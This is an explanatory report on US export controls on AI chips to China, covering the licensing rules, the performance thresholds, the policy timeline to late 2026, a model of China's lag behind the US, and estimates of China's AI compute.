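# US AI chip export controls on China: how they are meant to work, and whether easing them weakens them

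## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what does easing them mean?

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require companies to get a government license before sending the most powerful AI processors to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Its first rule, dated October 7, 2022, put advanced chips and the computers containing them on the list of controlled goods, added license requirements for supercomputers and chip factories in China, and widened US jurisdiction over products made abroad (BIS, 2022).

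The stated purpose of the controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, describes a risk that China will use advanced chips to train AI models and then use the models to improve weapons and surveillance. BIS also wrote in that document that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. These aims can conflict, and the argument over them has intensified since 2025, as the Trump administration has loosened and tightened the limits several times. Critics of the loosening think it erodes the controls and gives Beijing leverage in negotiations. Its defenders think chip sales sustain the American lead and hold back China's own chipmakers.

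### AI chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. The models behind chatbots consist mostly of multiplications and additions, many of which do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do them far faster than a conventional processor. Developers need these chips for both training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge quantities of text or images through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal numbers, called parameters. Inference runs the finished model, whether to answer a user's question or to drive an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The computing power available for training and inference is called "compute".

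Companies train frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given time, on very large fleets of chips. In June 2025, the AI company xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s in its Colossus fleet, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. All three chips come from Nvidia, the California company that sells most of the world's AI chips. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation and contain the same processor, but the H200 has more and faster memory. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened to stay within US limits for China. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and its flagship is the B300.

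Nvidia designs these chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the processors for both generations. Every leading AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked in layers beside the processor, and nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. The factories depend on chipmaking tools from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, whose sales to China fall under separate controls. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the chips are scarce and expensive because few companies can make them and the memory is in short supply. Having so few companies involved helps regulators, because rules that bind Nvidia, its American rival AMD and TSMC cover most of the advanced AI chips that anyone outside China can sell.

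### Licenses and the reach of US law

US chip controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States, such as a Hopper chip that travels from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler in a third country and on to a data center. DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), a law firm's explanation of the first rule, says the controls cover items made abroad if they are the "direct product" of American technology, software or factory equipment. This is known as the foreign direct product rule. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools or design software, so TSMC cannot make a chip above the limits for a Chinese customer without US permission, even if the customer's own engineers designed it. Chip factories must also presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting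 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption for some designers.

Sellers can export a chip that requires a license if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), deciding together with other agencies, approves their application. The approval rate depends on the review policy. Officials normally refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but judge each one on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing which chips need a license. When it moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected companies to submit about 100 more applications a year. Outsiders have trouble tracking the results because federal law requires BIS to withhold much of its licensing data.

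Whether a chip sale needs a license depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 17, 2023, companies headquartered in those countries or in Macau have needed a license wherever they operate, and so have their foreign subsidiaries. A Beijing company's data center in Singapore therefore falls under the same requirement as one in Beijing. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes companies' confusion about this rule by 2026, when BIS issued guidance confirming it.

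### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS decides which chips are too powerful mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition of TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions; each step is one multiplication followed by one addition. Manufacturers count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the data sheet. TPP is that speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

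The bit length is there for fairness between number formats. A chip can usually do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, at some cost in accuracy, and multiplying by the bits cancels the difference. The H20 illustrates this. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*:

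- 148 × 16 = 2,368
- 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 989 × 16 comes to roughly 15,800. (Nvidia's headline speed for the chip is twice as high, because it assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations. BIS does not count that shortcut.)

Under the October 2023 revision, a data-center chip needs a license for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Weaker chips can also need one, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters. The density test is meant to cover small processors that a buyer could combine to match a large one. The controls start at a density of 1.6 for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and at 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, so the 3.2 threshold applies. Its processor measures about 814 square millimeters,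 which gives it a density of about 2.9, and it therefore falls outside the controls. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits, as it had done with the H800 under the 2022 rule. That rule also took account of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 as an H100 with slower links.

Analysts compare countries' chip stocks by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same processing power, or "B300-equivalents", which use the newer B300 instead. By TPP, one H200 is one H100-equivalent and one H20 is about 0.15. These units measure theoretical peak processing power and don't account for software, reliability or memory.

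### Why memory bandwidth needs its own limit

Leaving out memory matters most for inference. The Institute for Progress notes that the chip's processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, usually limits inference.

A rough calculation shows why. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, about two operations per parameter, takes less than half a millisecond. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data, and a faster processor would hardly speed up the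 answer.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Most tokens per second for one user, 70-billion-parameter model | 57 | 48 | 69 |

The memory figures for the H20 and H100 come from the technology site Tom's Hardware, and those for the H200 come from *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a data page by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last row is calculated from these figures by division. On this measure, the weakened H20 beats the H100 by almost a fifth. When Nvidia's new China models appeared, SemiAnalysis similarly found that one of them was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. But in work that depends on processing power, Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at between 3.3 and 6.7 times slower than the H100.

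The advantage shrinks when a provider serves many people at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for the whole batch. By the same arithmetic, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at close to 300. Real systems also have to read each user's conversation from memory, which shifts both numbers. Extra memory also helps a chip serve more users at once. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as up to twice as fast as the H100 at inference, although they have the same processor, and in its single-chip tests the H200 handled batches two to four times as large.

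A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training much more than inference. BIS has since added memory bandwidth to its criteria. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits.

### The ways access can ease

"Easing the controls" can mean at least five different things, which differ in how much compute they let through and how easily the US government can reverse them.

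BIS can raise the performance limit above which a chip needs a license. If it set the limit above 15,800 TPP, with no density test, anyone could ship H200s to ordinary commercial buyers in China without a license and, in principle, in any quantity. BIS has not done this. The 21,000 TPP threshold in the January 2026 rule helps determine which chips get a more favorable review, but those chips still need a license.

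The H20 and the H200 received a looser licensing policy. Officials can still cap quantities, attach conditions or stop approving licenses, but they cannot recall chips that have already shipped. A license also does not guarantee a sale. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. Officials can also use licensing to restrict chips that fall below the published limit. Nvidia built the H20 to need no license, but the administration stopped its sale in April 2025.

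The government can also ease the controls by narrowing the list of countries they cover. In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement beyond China to other countries in its higher-risk groups, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended licensing worldwide, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the agency was also not enforcing country-based license requirements for these chips, except where the buyer or its parent had headquarters in China or another embargoed country. This kind of easing makes no Chinese purchase legal, but it removes a check on exports to countries through which chips could reach China.

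Remote access involves no shipment to China. A Chinese company rents computing power over the internet from chips in, say, Malaysia. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power this way is not an export, so a company that could not buy a chip could lawfully rent one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo from early 2026, called the cloud a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, now requires a license for renting large volumes of computing power. Providers can switch off rented computing power, unlike chips that have been sold.

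Finally, weak enforcement eases access without any change to the rules. Chips reach China through diversion, or smuggling, in which someone moves them to a forbidden buyer or country after a sale that looked legal. Of the five kinds of easing, this is the hardest to measure, because there are no applications to count. The Institute for Security and Technology also judges that the conditions on licensed H200 sales are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

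### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

Within about a month in the spring of 2025, Washington both tightened its chip controls, by stopping H20 sales, and eased them, by dropping the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Date | Step | Effect on Chinese access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First rule: licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
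| October 17, 2023 | Revision: TPP and density limits, more countries, Chinese firms abroad | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing | Tighter on paper only | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| April 2025 | Administration stops H20 sales | Tighter | Becher |
| May 2025 | BIS announces it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser, indirectly | Morrison Foerster |
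| July 2025 | Administration reverses the H20 ban | Looser | Becher |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15 percent of China chip revenue | Looser, for a fee | Becher |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales to approved customers, with 25 percent going to the US | Looser | ABC News |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
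| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese firms need licenses anywhere in the world | Unchanged | Crowell & Moring |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote-access rule takes effect; BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |

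## How is limiting chips supposed to slow Chinese AI?

Advocates of the controls expect a chip shortage to slow Chinese AI by limiting companies to smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The companies would also serve fewer users and agents, so they would earn less money and collect less data for the next model.

### From fewer chips to weaker AI

The compute used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by their usable speed and the length of the training run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ operations for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, a 90-day run of that size would take about 13,000 H100s or 87,000 H20s. A company can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it pays for more electricity and has to coordinate far more machines.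 According to *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the think tank RAND, China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200s.

AI companies use only a small part of their compute for final training runs. Epoch AI found that they use most of it for experiments, and that even the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final runs. Researchers need large experiments because many methods that help a small model fail in a big one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviewed the history of methods for improving models and concluded that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that is right, a chip shortage also slows the discovery of methods that would let developers use fewer chips.

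Inference takes much of the rest. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company without enough chips for inference has to ration its service, charge more or offer a smaller model. RAND compares AI agents to remote employees and says a country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many to work. The type of chip also matters. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Publications* list. This suggests that newer chips have improved faster in memory and chip-to-chip links than in speed. If so, a buyer limited to older chips would fall behind in agents faster than a count of H100-equivalents shows.

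Training also uses inference. Developers teach reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, and each attempt is inference. This is one reason the H20, weak in processing power but strong in memory, worried advocates of the controls.

The last link is that a company with fewer users has less revenue to spend on chips and fewer records of where its model fails. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects the advantages of having more users to reinforce one another and make the leader harder to catch (*Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). The evidence for this link is weaker than for the others, because Chinese companies are short of capital as well as chips. Chan's testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years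 with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Some of that gap would remain even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted.

Many Chinese companies also avoid part of the inference problem by publishing their models' weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, so that users abroad can run the models on their own chips. Chan credits this strategy with making Chinese models popular among developers in many countries, including the United States. But it brings in less revenue than a paid service, and developers who run private copies don't have to share any data with the company that made the model.

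### An ecosystem more than a single model

RAND argues that export controls can hold back a country's whole AI ecosystem more easily than they can stop any one training run. A country short of compute can still concentrate what it has on a few important models, but it will have fewer companies at the frontier, train fewer models at once and serve fewer users.

Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. OpenAI had about 1.7 million by the end of 2025. A rival with a tenth as many could still train several at once if it used its chips for little else. RAND could therefore predict in the spring of 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and still defend the controls.

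If RAND is right, a strong Chinese model does not prove that the controls have failed. Judging them requires data on compute, prices and use as well as model rankings. RAND's argument also makes it harder to show that the policy is wrong, because its defenders can say that almost any single Chinese success is consistent with the controls working.

### The military purpose

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. Other uses it named were designing and testing nuclear and hypersonic weapons and tracking Chinese citizens. A year later, the bureau put more weight on frontier models, which it feared would have military uses such as unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition,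 guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks.

Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce Department official at the time, described two aims in remarks published as WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*. One was to keep China from "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future models might have, and the other was to keep a relative advantage over China for military and national security purposes. These aims call for different policies. A capability that is dangerous in Chinese hands stays dangerous however far the United States advances, while a relative advantage allows for Chinese progress as long as the United States moves faster.

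By January 2026 the relative aim of staying ahead of China was dominant. When the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its review of H200 sales, it cited the need to maintain American technological superiority. Its conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers, were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. That is a less ambitious goal than the earlier policy's, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* as keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

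### Why not just block military buyers?

The January 2026 rule also requires exporters to certify that a sale does not breach the rules on military buyers and uses. Advocates of stricter controls doubt that such conditions can work, mainly because of China's policy of military-civil fusion. Under this policy, the government removes barriers between civilian research, commercial industry and the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2022 that this makes it harder to tell which goods are for forbidden uses. The 2022 rule covered the whole country, whereas many older controls applied only if the exporter knew of a forbidden use or the buyer was on a list of named organizations.

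There is also the technical reason that training a chatbot takes the same chips and much the same work as training a model for military planning, and a general model can do both jobs after some adaptation. An army can use a model without having the chips that trained it, as long as it has a copy of the weights, which many Chinese companies publish. Michael Horowitz, also writing for CFR, adds that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips. In a January 2025 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce official Matthew Borman described export controls as a unique tool for a technology with both civilian and military uses.

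RAND's argument about ecosystems complicates the military case for the controls. If a country short of chips can still concentrate them on a few priority projects, it can put military projects first, and the controls would hurt chatbots and office software well before they hurt the army. Limits on data-center chips are also less effective against some uses on the 2023 list, such as target recognition and autopilots, which often have to run on a computer small enough to fit inside a drone or missile. The controls can do more against military uses that need large amounts of compute, such as finding software vulnerabilities at scale or running thousands of agents for intelligence analysis. They can also slow the general AI progress that the armed forces draw on.

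### Why chips and not talent, data or electricity?

McGuire argued in the CFR discussion that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and trails only in hardware. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and over four years it built the equivalent of the entire US power grid. This abundant electricity lets Chinese companies use less energy-efficient chips.

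McGuire probably overstates China's strength in AI talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But the case for controlling chips also rests on how easily a government can control each input, so it doesn't require China to be equal in everything else.

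CNAS argues that policy can reach compute because it is physical and comes through a narrow, specialized supply chain. Governments have little hope of containing algorithms, which spread through published papers, job changes and conversation. Rival companies can also use the same method at the same time, and indefinitely, while a chip can be in only one place. Chips also lose their value quickly. If the leading companies triple their compute every year, a company that matches them today and buys no more chips will have a ninth of their compute in two years, so it has to keep buying to keep up.

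McGuire argues for limiting older chips too, because buyers can combine large numbers of them into data centers capable of training the best models. He also argues that a larger supply would let Chinese companies build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly found that some chips outside the original limits were nearly as useful for training as the controlled ones.

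### A simple model of the lag

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long a shortage of compute could delay a follower. In the model, the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and both multiply their compute by h each year. Better methods and data also divide the compute needed for any given capability by g each year. The leader first reaches some capability using an amount of compute C.

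- On that day, the follower can spend only C/k.
- After t years, the follower can spend (C/k) × hᵗ, and the capability takes only C/gᵗ.
- The follower catches up when these amounts are equal, which happens when (gh)ᵗ = k.

Solving for t gives:

**lag in years = ln k / ln(gh)**

With the illustrative values k = 10 and g = h = 3, the lag is 2.303 / 2.197 ≈ 1.05 years, or 12.6 months. If the leader has four times as much compute instead of ten times, the lag falls by five months, to 7.6 months.

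Because the formula uses the logarithm of k, each halving of the compute gap shortens the lag by the same amount, about 3.8 months with these inputs. Large changes in the number of chips therefore change the lag fairly modestly. The growth of the follower's compute can matter more. If it stopped, the lag behind the leader's current models would double to 25 months, and the compute gap would widen every year.

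The result also shows how far chip controls can achieve Kendler's two aims. As long as methods keep improving, a dangerous capability will take less and less compute, so the controls can delay China's access to it but not prevent it permanently. The relative advantage can last as long as the compute gap does. Even a follower that matches an older model has only 1/k of the leader's compute, so it can run far fewer copies.

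### What are realistic values for g and h?

Estimates of h mostly fall between about 2.6 and 5. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the November 2026 estimate of growth in raw compute was 2.6-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a higher figure, about fivefold a year, but it covers only the compute used to train the largest models.

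Estimates of g differ far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly 2 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 by tracking the cost of running open models at a given level of performance and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That measures inference efficiency, though, and the model uses training efficiency. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for training is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its much higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, which is close to what matters to a follower.

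| Inputs | g | h | Lag if k = 10 | Lag if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimates of both | 2 | 2.6 | 16.8 months | 10.1 months |
| Illustrative values | 3 | 3 | 12.6 months | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's growth, moderate g | 3 | 4 | 11.1 months | 6.7 months |
| OpenAI's growth, Ho's best guess | 10 | 4 | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| OpenAI's growth, MIRI's estimate | 60 | 4 | 5.0 months | 3.0 months |

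A follower can lag by only a short time and still have far less compute than the leader. In every row for k = 10, it has a tenth of the leader's compute on any given day. When progress is fast, it needs fewer months to make up that difference, but more progress happens in each month.

Estimates of g are shaky because companies rarely disclose their training compute, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of how comparing two models can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month's progress would give an annual rate of 5¹², or about 244 million.

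The model's results are similar to the observed gap. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. But the results in the table range from 3 to 17 months, so the match is only weak support for the model.

### Copying

The model assumes that both sides have equally good methods at any given time. If the leader's methods are better by some factor, that factor multiplies k in the formula. With g = h = 3, a threefold advantage from secret methods adds six months to the 12.6-month lag, while a threefold saving available only to the follower shortens it by six months.

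Companies that are behind do copy the leader quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading company jumped ahead and others then worked out what it had done. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

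Copying also helps the leader. Epoch AI points out that American companies read Chinese papers and study Chinese models too, and if both sides use the same trick, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, a delay the formula leaves out. The most one-sided form of copying is distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs. Ho tentatively judges that it reduces the compute followers need severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Estimates of g may already include part of this saving, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Subtracting the whole saving from the lag would then count that part twice.

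### Does scarcity make Chinese companies more efficient?

Chip shortages give Chinese companies a strong reason to save compute. Chan describes several of their methods: using only some of a model's parameters for each token, processing long texts with less compute, as DeepSeek does, and storing parameters with as few as 4 bits each. American companies work on similar techniques, but Chan considers efficiency more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

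Chip scarcity could undo the controls by pushing Chinese companies to become more efficient, but only if they improved faster than American companies and kept the gains to themselves. They are unlikely to keep the gains to themselves because they tend to publish their research. It is also doubtful that they would improve faster if progress in efficiency itself depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs about thirty times larger. By the paper's extrapolation, two innovations whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the progress in efficiency between 2017 and 2023.

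A follower with smaller training runs would get less from such innovations. If its g were 2 instead of 3, the lag in the illustrative case would rise from 12.6 to 15.4 months. The experiments used very little compute, though, and the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to the scale of large models. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and it's less clear that its benefits depend on scale.

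### AI that does AI research

Compute would matter more if AI systems took over much of the research. A company with more chips could then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, and g would depend on compute. If the leader used this advantage to double its methods' efficiency relative to the follower's each year, the lag would grow by about 3.8 months a year, even if the compute gap stayed the same.

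There are signs of a speedup. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In April 2026 Ho said the research gains were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected them to become so within a few years.

It is uncertain how far the leader could pull away. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and recombining the results. In that case, ten times as many AI researchers would produce much less than ten times the progress. The follower could also copy some of the leader's discoveries. But Ho expects the compute needed for training and experiments to remain a strong constraint on automated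 research, and a company can relieve that constraint only with more chips.

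## How much AI computing power does China have, and where does it come from?

Chinese companies have somewhere between a twentieth and a seventh of the world's AI compute. The low figure covers chips they own legally, and the high one adds smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. In a December 2026 study, Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimated that the top five American AI developers have, on average, about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18.

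With the illustrative values for g and h, the simple lag model gives a lag of about 10 months for a ratio of 6 and about 16 months for a ratio of 18.

Estimates of China's compute are uncertain because much of its AI industry discloses little. The biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with US regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). They found that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

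### How researchers estimate a country's compute

One method, which Epoch AI describes in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, is to use earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. Epoch AI then converts the chips to H100-equivalents and divides them among the buyers, using evidence such as the buyers' own accounts and capital spending.

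Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Their share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25 percent, equivalent to some 5 million H100s, and the five biggest American owners together had more than 70 percent. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but excludes chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling closes much of the gap with the American owners, because that would take millions of chips.

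Ownership is also different from use. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If Oracle rents a chip it owns to a Chinese company, the chip still counts as American.

Customs records show which country chips end up in, regardless of who owns them. From these records and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) similarly puts almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. But customs categories mix AI servers with other computers, and smugglers have a strong incentive to misdescribe their cargo. The records also end at the border, so they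 can't show who uses a chip after it is installed.

Researchers can also look for data centers using satellite images and public documents, which gives the most direct evidence but only covers the sites they find. In July 2026, Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites, which accounted for roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). Only three of the top 60 were in China. Some of that gap may be due to missing data. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and the industry opaque.

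### Where China's compute comes from

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to add up computing power from every source, including the illegal and rented ones that the sales method leaves out. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The last column of the table compares the running total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the leading chip designers worldwide.

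| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Running total as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.3% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 9.1% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 14.2% |

Published figures disagree mostly because they count different categories of chips. In the running total, legal imports and Huawei's chips alone come to 5.8 percent, close to Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent for the same categories. These two figures are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. All the chips inside China come to about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent from customs records. The share reaches a seventh only when rented chips are included.

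ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide for a 90 percent range. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones, as if the estimates for all four sources had to be too high or too low together. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million. This narrower range does not account for errors that affect several sources at once, such as ChinaTalk's failure to subtract chips that have burned out.

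#### Legal imports

The legal total is the most reliable of the four because the sellers are public companies. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s, Nvidia's 2020 chip, before the first controls. Over the following year, they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 limits. They bought about 1.5 million H20s before the administration stopped those sales in April 2025. The H20s account for about three-quarters of the legally imported chips but only half of their processing power. The count includes no H200s because those orders were still awaiting regulatory approval.

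#### Chinese chips

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit comes next with an estimated 470,000 chips, but these are so much weaker that their combined computing power equals only 70,500 H100s. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's chip unit account for most of the rest.

Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China during 2025, according to Epoch AI, mainly because official Nvidia exports had paused. That ranking uses the speeds listed on the chips' data sheets. ChinaTalk warns that how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice is an open question, so the total for domestic chips may overstate the work they can do.

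#### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled compute nearly equals all the compute that Chinese companies have ever legally bought from foreign makers. Epoch AI's median estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which it puts at about a third of China's total. This figure includes only hardware physically moved into China. Using it would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3 million H100-equivalents.

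#### Capacity rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk started with data centers abroad that serve particular Chinese companies. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk then used tender documents and press reports to add ranges for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centers, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A simulation repeatedly drew values from all these ranges, and the median result was 1,026,000. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would answer.

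King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. ChinaTalk's medians, reached by a different method, imply a similar 56 percent. But King's figure depends on the share she assumes, so the agreement does not confirm that Chinese companies actually rent this much.

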